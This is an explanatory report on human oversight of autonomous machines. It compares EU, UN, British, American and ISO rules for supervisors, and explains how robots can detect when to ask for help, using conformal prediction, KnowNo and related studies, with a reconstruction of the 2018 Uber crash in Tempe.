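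The Omnibus also changed which machines the article applies to. Products in Section A of Annex I, such as medical devices, fall directly under the AI Act's high-risk rules, while products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, stay under their own sector's laws. In its recitals to the Omnibus, the European Union describes Section B systems as "for most purposes, not directly subject" to the Act and expects the sector laws to adopt matching requirements "in due course".

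According to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B because applying the AI Act and the EU's machinery law together might cause overlaps. The law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* confirms that only a few of the AI Act's provisions still apply to machinery. The Commission must now copy the high-risk requirements, including human oversight, into the machinery law through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that the legislature has empowered it to adopt.

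The AI Act's rule on human oversight will directly govern a stroke detector, but not a robotaxi, an airliner or a factory robot. It also won't directly govern the delivery robot, which is probably machinery. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, by the French occupational-risk body Eurogip, points out that the practical effect depends on what the delegated acts contain. Until those acts arrive, manufacturers may use standards written for the AI Act to show that a machine complies.

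### The oversight standards are still drafts

To comply with a law, companies usually follow a harmonised standard, which is a European technical document. Authorities presume that a company that meets the standard also meets the law (the "presumption of conformity"), so a standard could supply the figure that Article 14 lacks.

The European standard on oversight has changed its number. VDE's guidance names EN 18229-1 as the standard that would help companies comply with the oversight requirements, but the May 2026 draft of that part, CEN and CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. Oversight moved to a new Part 3. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's entry for the project, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), still listed Part 3 as covering both oversight and transparency. By August, Part 3 covered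 only oversight. The German edition of the Part 3 draft, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), was open for public comment until 7 October 2026. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, are speeding up their AI standards under what CEN and CENELEC (2025) called an exceptional and temporary measure.

The draft, prEN 18229-3, gives much more operational detail than the Act. It sorts oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. Review after the event may suit a loan refusal that a bank can reverse, but it can't undo a pedestrian's injuries after a robot hits them. The draft also has clauses on the time available to react, overloaded overseers, and cases where real-time human intervention isn't technically possible. The last clause is welcome because assuming that a person can always intervene encourages companies to pretend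 that their systems allow it.

The most promising clause, "Testing for automation bias", goes further than the Act, which requires only that overseers be aware of the bias. Article 14 will have the beginnings of a pass mark if the final standard makes providers test real overseers on cases the system gets wrong, but not if providers only have to document that they considered the matter. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes this choice as the central difficulty. Checklists are simple but may not work, and experiments with people take a lot of resources because systems and workplaces vary so much.

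ISO/IEC 42105, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), covers the same subject. It became a draft international standard in November 2025, with comments due by 16 February 2026. It offers guidance, which may help a company design an overseer's job, but an assessor needs requirements to certify against.

### The Machinery Regulation

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which replaces the Machinery Directive from 20 January 2027, has its own rule for the person in charge, and it is quite different from Article 14. The regulation excludes most road vehicles, aircraft and weapons, but covers "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning mobile machines that can perform all their essential safety functions "without permanent interaction of an operator".

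A machine of this kind must, "where relevant", have a supervisory function, a remote link through which a person receives information and alerts and may order the machine only to stop, start, or move to a safe position and a safe state. The person doesn't have to watch all the time, but the machine must be unable to operate when the link is not active.

That is close to what Chiodo and colleagues call trivial monitoring. At the trench, a supervisor could leave the robot where it was, restart it or send it somewhere safe. On a plain reading, the supervisor could not use this link to tell the robot to go left of the digger. A manufacturer might allow that by adding a remote-control mode, in which the operator legally becomes a driver. The machine would then have to stop automatically if the driver lost control or the machine received no valid signal within a set time.

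The supervisor can't cancel a safety function either. The control system must carry out those functions by itself, even while following the supervisor's orders. If the supervisor orders the robot to start while a child is standing in front of it, the robot must not move. British nuclear inspectors expect a similar limit on control-room operators.

The regulation also discourages relying on a person's constant attention. Designers must take into account the principle of "avoiding monitoring that requires lengthy concentration" and must limit the need for operators to intervene. A robot design that depends on someone watching a screen for eight hours to keep it safe would be hard to reconcile with either provision.

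The rule on supervisors' orders looks harder to apply. Read literally, it allows orders, including "stop", only while the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area. If the video link failed, the supervisor would not be allowed to order a remote stop just when they most wanted one. The drafters were presumably thinking of orders to start and move, and expected the machine to stop by itself.

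The other, more serious difficulty is that the link must alert the supervisor to "unforeseen or dangerous situations" that need intervention. A robot can do this for a trench that it can't classify, but not for the tarpaulin. The regulation qualifies all its safety requirements by accepting that the state of the art may make some objectives unattainable, in which case the designer must come as close as possible. A manufacturer would probably need that allowance for unforeseen situations.

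### Oxa's driverless tractor

Manufacturers of most machines can declare their own compliance. The regulation removes that option for safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and perform safety functions, and for machines with such systems embedded in them. Both need assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised. The criteria for putting a category on this stricter list include a lack of suitable standards and uncertainty in existing risk assessment methods, and learned perception could meet both.

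In December 2026, the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified a driverless terminal tractor with software from Oxa, an Oxford company. Terminal tractors move trailers around ports and logistics yards. Browning (2026), in *Oxa autonomous tractor secures EU certification for AI safety*, reports that the assessment covered perception, collision avoidance and cybersecurity, and that TÜV SÜD had never before certified a machine in which AI performs safety functions. Oxa's founder, Paul Newman, reads the new rule broadly, as ending self-declaration for any machine that relies on machine learning for safety. The phrase "self-evolving" leaves some room for argument about whether the rule covers software that stops learning before it is sold.

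Other driverless tractors came earlier. Tech.eu's *FERNRIDE becomes first in Europe to earn TÜV SÜD certification* (2025) reports that TÜV SÜD certified the safety concept and system design of one from the German company Fernride in July 2025, under the old directive. Oxa's certificate is new because its safety claim relies on the AI. A few years ago, an assessor would normally have wanted that claim to rest on a conventional scanner and a simple stop circuit. The certificate is therefore a substantial step for the second position, certifying the machine by itself.

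The certificate covers only some of what determines whether a port is safe. According to Business Quarter's *British autonomous technology secures EU certification* (2026), Oxa takes responsibility as manufacturer for the complete vehicle, but whoever runs a site must still assess the risks of using it there. The port therefore has to consider, for example, how many tractors one supervisor looks after and what else that supervisor has to do. Elish found a similar gap in the certification of autopilots. The first certified tractors are also going to Dubai, outside the EU, where a joint venture will use them in working ports.

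### Cars and lorries

Road rules show most clearly how differently regulators treat the machine and the person. UN Regulation No. 157, in force since 2021, covers cars that drive themselves on motorways while a driver sits ready to take over. The original version sets a numerical test for a slower vehicle cutting in. If the automated car is closing on it at v metres per second, it must avoid a collision whenever the time left before impact is at least

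v/(2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

At a closing speed of 12 metres per second, this comes to 1.35 seconds, or 16.2 metres. The gap shrinks by 4.2 metres during the car's 0.35-second reaction time, and by another 12 metres while the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared to match the other vehicle's speed. The rule applies only if the other vehicle's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. An engineer can test on a track whether the car meets this rule.

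The standard for the driver is much vaguer. The car must check that someone is in the seat with the belt fastened, and must look for signs of availability such as eye or head movements. When it needs the driver, it issues a request to take over, called a transition demand in the regulation. If nobody responds, it may begin to stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request. At 130 kilometres per hour, the limit since a later amendment, the car covers about 360 metres in that time. The checks are useful for establishing that the driver is awake, but the regulation contains no test of how well drivers steer in the seconds after they take over.

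European Union law has allowed driverless vehicles on the market since 2022. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the detailed requirements. As adopted, it allows remote assistance to a fully automated vehicle but not remote driving. The 2022 text also suggests a target of one death per 10 million hours of operation, as an indication of what authorities might accept. Waymo's fleet has driven for roughly 18 million hours, by the estimate given earlier, and at the target rate about two people would have died in that time. A fleet's record can be used to test this target, but not aviation's figure of one in a billion.

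Germany had already defined the remote person's job in a 2021 law. A driverless vehicle on a public road there needs a "technical supervisor", who must be able to switch off the automation and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes. If an order from the supervisor would endanger people, the vehicle must not carry it out and must enter a minimal risk condition. These rules suit the trench rather well, since a person can approve a way round it and the vehicle still checks that decision. Tech.eu's *Einride and Lidl deploy Germany's first driverless cab-less truck on public roads* (2026) reported in September 2026 that a lorry with no driver's cab was carrying goods between Lidl sites under a German permit.

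The UN has also drafted a broader regulation for all automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones. A working group approved the draft in January 2026 and sent it for a vote that June. It relies less on fixed manoeuvres and more on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring after sale. The vehicle should be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

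UL 4600, a voluntary American standard whose third edition appeared in 2023, also centres on the safety case. It was written for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision. It lists topics the safety case must address, requires an independent assessment, and requires companies to track safety indicators after launch to check whether their assumptions hold. It sets no minimum standard for the vehicle's road performance. A company that relies on remote staff in its safety argument must support that part with evidence too. This brings UL 4600 closer than most road rules to the third position, which treats the person as a part to be tested.

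### Britain's test for self-driving

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its own equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention" in the driving. A car that needs a watchful driver doesn't meet this definition, however well it drives, so a manufacturer can't obtain authorisation for a self-driving feature and then make up for its weaknesses by telling the owner to pay attention.

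People still have roles under the Act. Some features require a "user-in-charge" in the vehicle, who must take over after a transition demand. The vehicle must give reasonable notice and cope safely if the person fails to respond. A licensed operator is responsible for journeys without a user-in-charge. The government has aimed to bring the full scheme into effect in the second half of 2027.

Under the Act's safety standard, authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, but it has no numerical value yet because there are no separate crash records for careful and competent drivers.

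A Statement of Safety Principles is supposed to fill in the details. The government's 2026 draft covers traffic rules, vehicle control, hazards, weather, predictable behaviour, operating limits and vulnerable road users. ITS UK, the trade body for transport technology, called the draft a sensible foundation in its *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026), but asked for clear definitions, objective metrics and practical evidence requirements. Developers need measurable targets because they can't design a car to be "careful" until someone decides how careful it must be.

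### Aircraft and drones

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI partly by how much authority the human user keeps. Its 2024 guidance describes six sublevels.

| Level | What the AI does | The person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full |
| 1B | Supports decisions | Full |
| 2A | Carries out tasks in cooperation with the person | Full |
| 2B | Works towards a shared goal and can take decisions | Partial |
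| 3A | Acts by itself under supervision | Limited, after an alert |
| 3B | Acts by itself without supervision | None |

The scale lets regulators demand more evidence as the person's authority shrinks. However, the 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, so manufacturers have no agreed route to approval for AI that acts by itself. This is partly why a pilot remains involved in decisions. In November 2025, EASA proposed a first set of formal specifications based on the guidance.

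American drone regulation is moving towards allowing more automated flight. Under rules from 2016, a certified remote pilot must normally keep a small drone in sight. In August 2025, the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the operator's line of sight, so companies would no longer need individual waivers. An "operations supervisor" would be responsible for the whole operation, and "flight coordinators" would oversee flights and intervene when necessary. Neither would need a pilot's licence. The drones would fly themselves, and coordinators would give simple commands instead of steering.

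The required proof would also change, with manufacturers declaring that their drones meet FAA-accepted standards instead of getting traditional certification for each type of aircraft. This is reasonable for light drones over thinly populated land. But it relies heavily on the standards, and a product standard for the drone leaves out things like the coordinator's ability to notice trouble across several drones.

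### Factory robots and humanoids

ISO 10218, last revised in 2025, does not require a person to oversee a factory robot in automatic operation. The robot's safety depends on guards, limits on its force, or a calculated separation distance between the robot and people. Engineers must show that each safety function is reliable enough. The 2011 edition set a default of roughly SIL 2 for safety-related controls, while the 2025 edition sets a level for each function.

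When a technician has to stand beside a moving robot to program it, the standard gives the technician a precisely defined safety role. The robot may move at no more than 250 millimetres per second, and only while the technician holds a switch in its middle position. It stops if the technician lets go or squeezes harder, because a frightened person may do either. Few rules for overseers account for human failure this well.

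Humanoid robots violate a basic assumption of factory safety, that cutting the power makes a machine safe. A robot that balances on two legs falls over when it loses power, perhaps onto the person who pressed the stop button. In 2025, ISO began work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial robots that must actively keep their balance. Until such a standard is complete, the requirement for a stop button and a "safe state" is hard to interpret for these machines. A humanoid may need several seconds of working software to sit down, so that software would be part of the emergency stop.

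### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not mean that a person must approve every shot, although people often read it that way. The directive allows autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A commander might exercise judgment beforehand by choosing the area, the time and the type of target.

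American officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, because a missile defence system with seconds to react needs a different amount of human judgement than a planned strike. That is fair, but it means outsiders have no way to show that a particular weapon allows too little judgement.

The directive sets firmer requirements for the weapon. Developers must test it under realistic conditions, including against adversaries who adapt. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or get further instructions. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. These requirements have a lot in common with the "meaningful human certification" that Cummings proposed.

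### The rules compared

| Instrument and status | Must a person be present? | What must the person be able to do? | What proof is needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Yes, as an overseer | Understand, interpret, override, stop | Documents and a conformity assessment, with no minimum catch rate |
| EU Machinery Regulation (from 20 January 2027) | A remote supervisor, where relevant | Stop, start, move to safety | Independent assessment if machine learning performs safety functions |
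| UN Regulation No. 157 (in force) | Yes, in the driver's seat | Take over on request | Numerical tests of the car, and a check that the driver is available |
| EU driverless vehicle rules (in force) | Not on board | Assist, but not drive | Tests, an audit and an indicative limit on deaths |
| UL 4600 (voluntary) | No | Whatever the safety case relies on | A safety case with independent assessment |
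| British Automated Vehicles Act (not yet fully in effect) | Depends on the feature | Respond to a transition demand, if there is a user-in-charge | Authorisation against the "careful and competent" standard |
| EASA guidance (2024) | Yes, at the levels it covers | Keep full or partial authority | Evidence that increases with the level |
| FAA drone rule (as proposed in 2025) | Yes, remotely | Supervise and intervene | Manufacturer's declaration |
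| ISO 10218 (2025 edition) | Not in automatic operation | Hold the enabling switch when programming nearby | A reliability level for each safety function |
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023 version) | Not at the moment of attack | Exercise "appropriate" judgement | Realistic testing and senior review |

Article 14 and Directive 3000.09 both require human judgement, but neither sets a threshold for how good it must be. A company or military can comply by arranging for a capable person to be there, and an outsider would struggle to show that the arrangement fails. The British definition of autonomous travel is at the other extreme, because a vehicle doesn't meet it if someone is watching in order to intervene immediately. The Machinery Regulation and the EU's driverless vehicle rules are in between, since they allow a remote person but don't let that person steer.

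The exclusions probably protect people better than a vague duty to supervise would, because a manufacturer that is forbidden by law to count on a watching driver has to make the car safe when nobody is watching. But the rules also give up some of the help a person could offer, such as help from the machinery supervisor at the trench.

*Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) discusses a report on AI regulation that the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published on 14 September 2026. For automated decisions about people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, the committee concluded that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement. It wanted the reviewer to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the system's output. The committee's findings are recommendations to the government and don't change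 the law.

Tom Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds the engineering condition that the reviewer must have the permission and the practical power to act on that view in the time available. He also says the person affected needs a way to challenge the decision, which the machine standards mostly leave out. For the delivery robot, that person might be a wheelchair user it keeps forcing into the road. Without a complaint, the operator might never learn of the problem, because each journey looks successful from the robot's camera.

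The committee's test is stricter than Article 14 on independence but, like Article 14, sets no numerical requirements. An independent reviewer also has to know which decisions to review. Under the Machinery Regulation, UN Regulation No. 157 and one category of the draft European standard, the person acts when the machine raises an alert. Neither Article 14 nor the Machinery Regulation sets a minimum share of dangerous situations that the machine must recognise in time to alert the person.

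## Whether a machine can tell when it needs help

A person who responds only to alerts can prevent an accident only if the machine raises an alert in time. The safety of keeping people on call, instead of having them watch all the time, therefore depends on how well the machine notices its own likely mistakes. The delivery robot notices its likely mistake at an open trench but not at the tarpaulin.

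### Signals of doubt

A model is well calibrated if the confidence it reports matches how often it is right. When a robot's vision software labels 1,000 pictures with 90 percent confidence, about 900 of the labels should be correct. Engineers can test this on pictures with known answers and rescale the confidence if it is too high. Chow's rule for handing over to a human depends on calibrated confidence.

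Calibration describes an average, though. Suppose 990 of the 1,000 pictures show ordinary pavement and the other 10 show tarpaulins over holes. If the software gets 900 of the pavement pictures right and all the tarpaulin pictures wrong, it is still perfectly calibrated at 90 percent.

*Adaptive Autonomy in Human-on-the-Loop Vision-Based Robotics Systems* (Abraham, Carmichael and colleagues, 2021) separates a model's confidence in one decision from its reliability in the current conditions. In its example, a rescue drone trained on few snowy pictures spots a possible victim in snow, with a confidence of 0.43. The drone normally acts by itself under supervision, but here it would ask the operator to confirm before breaking off its search. The paper proposes this design and leaves most of the implementation to later work. It also warns that a model can be wrong with high confidence when conditions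 differ from its training data, so unfamiliar conditions will not always produce a score as low as 0.43.

A machine can also check whether its input is unfamiliar. A neural network turns each picture into a list of numbers, and engineers can measure how far a new list lies from those of the training pictures. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which treats a deviation as larger if the training data varied little in that direction. If one number typically varied by 1 and another by 10, a deviation of 5 is large for the first and small for the second. The method needs no examples of failures, which helps when a machine rarely fails.

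A distance-based detector will miss a tarpaulin that looks like pavement, because the network produces similar numbers for both. It can also raise an alarm for something new but harmless, like Christmas decorations on a lamp post. Seligmann and colleagues pair it with a second detector and report that the two catch different failures.

Engineers can also look for disagreement between several trained models or, as Abraham and colleagues suggest, between repeated runs of one model with random parts switched off. *FailureSpot* (2026) describes a check that needs less computation, which compares a robot's latest plan with its previous one over the period that both cover.

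Agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right if they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) gave a language model 20 versions of the same prompt, and in some scenarios it never chose the right option. Disagreement can also be harmless. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) point out in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* that a robot can grasp a cup in several good ways, so it may be unsure which to use and still succeed.

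### Conformal prediction

None of these signals determines how much doubt should trigger a request. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for setting that threshold with a guarantee. The delivery company could choose, for example, a guarantee that its robot's remaining options include the right detour at least 90 percent of the time.

1. Collect 99 past obstacles for which someone has identified the right way round. These are the calibration cases.
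2. Score each case as 1 minus the confidence that the software gave to the right answer. If it gave the right answer 0.7, the score is 0.3. A high score means that the software did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. At a new obstacle, keep every option that scores 0.85 or less, which means every option with a confidence of at least 0.15.

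If the software gives "left of the digger" 0.62, "right of the digger" 0.30 and everything else less than 0.15, two options remain and the robot asks for help. If it gives "left of the digger" 0.90, only that option remains and the robot goes left.

If the new obstacle comes from the same mix of situations as the 99 old ones, the score of its right answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of landing in the first 90 places, where it is no higher than the threshold and the right answer stays in the set. This guarantee holds however good or poor the software is, but poor software produces a higher threshold, so it keeps more options and asks for help more often.

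The 90 percent is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases. With any particular set of 99 cases, the true rate will usually be between 84 and 96 percent. Ren and colleagues used 400 cases and a stricter threshold so that the promised rate would hold for 99 percent of the calibration sets they might have drawn.

### KnowNo

Ren and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind built this method into a robot planner called KnowNo. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the planner adds a fifth, "an option not listed here". The model rates all five, and conformal prediction removes the unlikely ones. If more than one remains, the robot asks a person to choose. For example, if a person tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one, the robot should ask which one to use.

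In a task with several steps, each action changes what the robot faces next, so KnowNo uses whole tasks as calibration cases rather than single decisions. It scores each task by the lowest confidence the model assigned to the right answer at any step.

| Test on real robots | Target | Success without help | Success with help | How often it asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting toy food by a person's tastes | 75% | 38% | 74% | 92% of trials |
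| Moving objects in an office kitchen | 85% | 51% | 76% | 67% of trials |

The kitchen robot chose the right plan 87 percent of the time but still missed its target, because it sometimes failed to carry the plan out. The guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and it assumes that the robot's list of objects is correct and that the person always answers faithfully. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen test with GPT-3.5, without the physical robot. That model was biased towards the options labelled D and E, and it met the planning target only by asking for help in 86 percent of cases.

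These figures are out of date because language models have improved greatly since 2023, and they come from tests designed to be ambiguous. The method is still in use and still has the same weakness. If several options remain and all are wrong, the person can halt the robot. It is more dangerous when only one option remains and it is wrong, because the robot then doesn't ask for help. This could happen at the tarpaulin if the software gave "pavement" a score of 0.98, leaving it as the only option.

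*Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* (2026) shows the risk of relying completely on prediction sets. In a toy driving experiment with street pictures, a rule that planned only for the hazards in the set began to do worse once the sets could miss the truth in more than about 3 percent of cases, while a more cautious rule stayed stable.

### Robots that ask, 2025 and 2026

KnowNo chose between plans written in words. Many newer robots use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. These robots' errors often build up gradually, as when a gripper drifts away from a carrot, so there may be no single wrong choice to catch.

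*INSIGHT* (Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald, 2025) tested help requests for such a model on a robot arm in a toy kitchen. Its conformal thresholds were set to miss at most 20 percent of the steps at which the robot needed help. The better of the two thresholds calibrated on step-by-step labels met that target, catching 82 percent of those steps, but only 32 percent of its alarms were justified, so the guarantee was not very useful by itself. A small network trained on the same kind of labels caught 78 percent, and 80 percent of its alarms were justified. The network used the changes in the model's uncertainty within each step, while the conformal method used one summary number.

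Yuan and colleagues dealt with KnowNo's assumption that the robot can carry out any plan it picks. Their robot predicts the outcomes of several possible movements, describes each in words and has a vision-language model pick the one that fits the instruction. The model can also pick "none of the above". If several outcomes remain after the conformal step, the robot asks what the person meant. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks the person to correct its movements, which takes them much longer than answering a question. Yuan and colleagues report a 30 percent improvement in ambiguous situations over methods without calibration, in which the vision-language model was often overconfident.

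In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) use software that predicts how far a robot's next movement will be from an expert's, and asks the expert for help when the predicted gap exceeds a limit. To choose the limit, they run complete tasks with each candidate and accept it only if the robot fails so few times that the result would be unlikely at the maximum permitted failure rate. For example, a robot with a true failure rate of 20 percent would have less than a 1 percent chance of failing 25 or fewer times in 200 runs. From the accepted limits, they pick the one that results in the fewest requests for help.

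In simulation, this approach met the target success rate in 11 of 12 settings and reached 78.9 percent against a target of 80 in the other. The paper also compares different signals for one of its three models.

| When the robot asked | Share of decision points | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0% | 62.8% |
| At random | 49.0% | 65.5% |
| When the scene looked unlike stored examples | 59.6% | 68.1% |
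| When the model spread its probability over many actions | 59.1% | 70.2% |
| When the software predicted a large error | 49.0% | 72.0% |

Choosing when to ask for help raised the success rate by 6.5 percentage points over asking equally often at random, which is good evidence that these models have some usable information about their own errors. But the robot asked at half of its decision points and still failed 28 percent of the tasks. On the longest tasks, it asked at 66 percent of decision points and succeeded 43 percent of the time. The "expert" it asked was another trained model, which, unlike a person, doesn't get tired or take a minute to answer.

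Some systems use triggers that don't rely on the model's confidence. *AURA* (2026) covers city navigation in which a person and a machine share control. In its simulated evaluation, the machine needed a takeover if obstacles or walls covered more than 10 percent of its planned path in the camera image. This rule would catch a confident plan to drive into a wall if the vision software recognised the wall. In aviation, *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) predicts an aircraft's future state and uses conformal prediction to judge whether it will be safe. The monitor doesn't yet model the pilot's reaction, which would change the prediction.

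### When new cases differ from old ones

The conformal guarantee is an average over cases, like calibration. Suppose a robot makes 90 percent of its deliveries by day, and its prediction sets contain the right answer 94 percent of the time by day and 54 percent of the time at night. The overall rate is 90 percent, which meets a 90 percent guarantee, but for a customer who orders only at night the rate is 54 percent.

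Engineers can reduce this problem by calibrating separately for each group of cases. *Equalized Coverage in Motion Control Performance Prediction for Self-Adaptive Road Vehicles* (2026) applies the idea to predictions of how well a vehicle will carry out a manoeuvre. However, engineers have to choose the groups and collect enough cases for each, and they won't create a group for cases they haven't thought of, such as tarpaulins.

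The assumption that new cases resemble the calibration cases is a more serious limit. *Equalized Coverage* says its intervals stay valid for any manoeuvre that is "in-sample", but accepts that uncertainty from the open environment remains. When Karli and colleagues moved the objects around and added new ones, all their monitors performed worse. The conformal thresholds still caught most steps that needed help, but they also raised many false alarms, and their overall accuracy was close to chance.

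There are several ways to relax the assumption, all of which need information about the new conditions. The most direct is to calibrate again. Liu and colleagues studied a robot that stores each correction from the expert and consults it later. Because this changes the robot's behaviour and makes the old limit unreliable, they drew fresh calibration cases after every update. They prove that the guarantee then holds across all the planned rounds, and in their simulations the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often as its memory grew. A simulator can supply new cases overnight, but a company with robots on real pavements would have to collect them there.

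Adaptive methods adjust the threshold during use, so that the machine asks for help more readily after each error and less readily after successes. This can keep the long-run error rate near its target even if conditions change. But these methods need feedback on whether each decision was right, and the correction comes only after a mistake. That may be acceptable when the mistake is a late grocery delivery, but not when it is a robot driving into a covered trench.

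*SAFECAST* (2026) tries to prepare for change by training and calibrating a failure detector on deliberately altered scenes, which should help with similar changes. *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (Bakirtzis, Carr and colleagues, 2022) proposes that a regulator approve particular uses in particular contexts, starting with a few under close supervision, and revise the list as evidence comes in. A robot calibrated in dry suburbs would then not be allowed to work in a snowy city centre. This is probably the most honest way to handle the assumption, because it limits where the machine can operate instead of relying on it to detect that it has left the conditions it was calibrated for.

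### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash was a different kind of failure. The car's data clearly showed uncertainty, but nobody had linked that uncertainty to a timely request for help. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo was driving itself at about 44 miles per hour along a lit road in Tempe, Arizona. A 49-year-old woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away.

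| Seconds before impact | Label | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Judged that she was not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Treated her as stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Treated her as a new, stationary object |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Switched between "stationary" and "travelling along the next lane" |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Treated her as stationary, then as travelling along the next lane |
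| 1.5 | Other | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Recognised an emergency and held back the brakes for 1 second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown |

Each time the label changed, the software discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

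Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried about false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car gave no alert when it began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to make the impact less severe. By a rough calculation, braking at the maximum force the software allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact would have cut the impact speed from 39 miles per hour to less than 20, if the brakes had reached that force immediately.

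The operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down towards it for 34 percent of the time the car was moving, including once for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about 6 seconds before impact and looked up about 1 second before. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman, and braked only afterwards.

The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had 2 to 4 seconds to see the woman and start to respond. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision among the contributing factors. Uber had cameras facing its operators but rarely checked the recordings, and about five months before the crash it had cut the crew from two people to one.

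An alert based on the unstable label might have helped even this operator. The label had already changed twice by 4.2 seconds before impact. According to the NTSB's braking figures, the car could still have stopped in time if full braking had begun about 2.1 seconds before impact. An alert at 4.2 seconds would have left the operator about 2.1 seconds to look up, understand and brake. Li and colleagues cite reaction times of 1 to 2.5 seconds, so it would have been close. The same rule might also have triggered an alert for every bush and trailer along the route that the system could not classify consistently.

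The Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had disabled, looks like the better remedy. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements and found that the car would have avoided her in 17 and slowed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber had switched the system off partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and kept Volvo's braking on. It also removed the one-second delay and made the software remember an object's path when the object's label changed. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 miles per hour on a one-mile loop.

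### Asking too often and asking too rarely

Setting any threshold for asking for help means choosing between two kinds of error, as Uber did with its delay. The figures from Karli and colleagues imply that their robot needed help at about 27 percent of steps. At that rate, the two monitors would perform roughly as follows over 1,000 steps.

| Monitor | Needed help and asked | Needed help and didn't ask | Asked without need |
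|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal threshold | 221 | 49 | 463 |
| Trained network | 212 | 58 | 53 |

With the conformal threshold, the machine catches 9 more problems but makes about 420 more requests for help. If each request costs £50, as in the trench example, each additional problem caught costs about £2,300. That is worth paying to avoid a £10,000 accident, but not to save £500 of groceries.

This assumes that the operator treats the 684th request as carefully as the first. If so many needless requests led the operator to approve just 5 percent of the necessary ones without checking, the loss of 11 catches would exceed the gain of 9. Several robots may also ask for help at once, so even a careful operator may answer too late.

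Help can also make a system perform worse. In *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026), a study of software agents, automated guidance given once in every task lowered one model's test score by 9.9 percentage points, though it helped another model. The study involved no people, but an operator who interrupts a robot that is doing fine could have a similar effect.

As machines improve and need help less often, a larger share of their requests will be false alarms unless their detection also improves. Suppose a better robot needs help at only 1 step in 1,000, and the trained network keeps the same detection and false alarm rates. The robot would still ask needlessly at about 7 percent of the other steps, so only about one request in 90 would be necessary. To keep half of the requests necessary, the network's false alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of roughly 90.

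The timing of a request for help also matters. Karli and colleagues also trained a network only on whether each run succeeded, not on labels for each step. It interrupted about one in eight successful runs, while the network trained with step-by-step labels averaged 0.7 requests per successful run. But in failed runs, it first requested help at around step 8, compared with step 6 for the other network, and sometimes only after the robot had stalled.

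A slow robot on a pavement can request help early and frequently, because an unnecessary stop usually delays it by a few minutes. A car at 44 miles per hour travels about 20 metres every second, and unnecessary hard braking may cause a rear-end collision. A car can request advice about a blocked road ahead, but in the Tempe crash the software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, when the only useful response left was to brake without asking.

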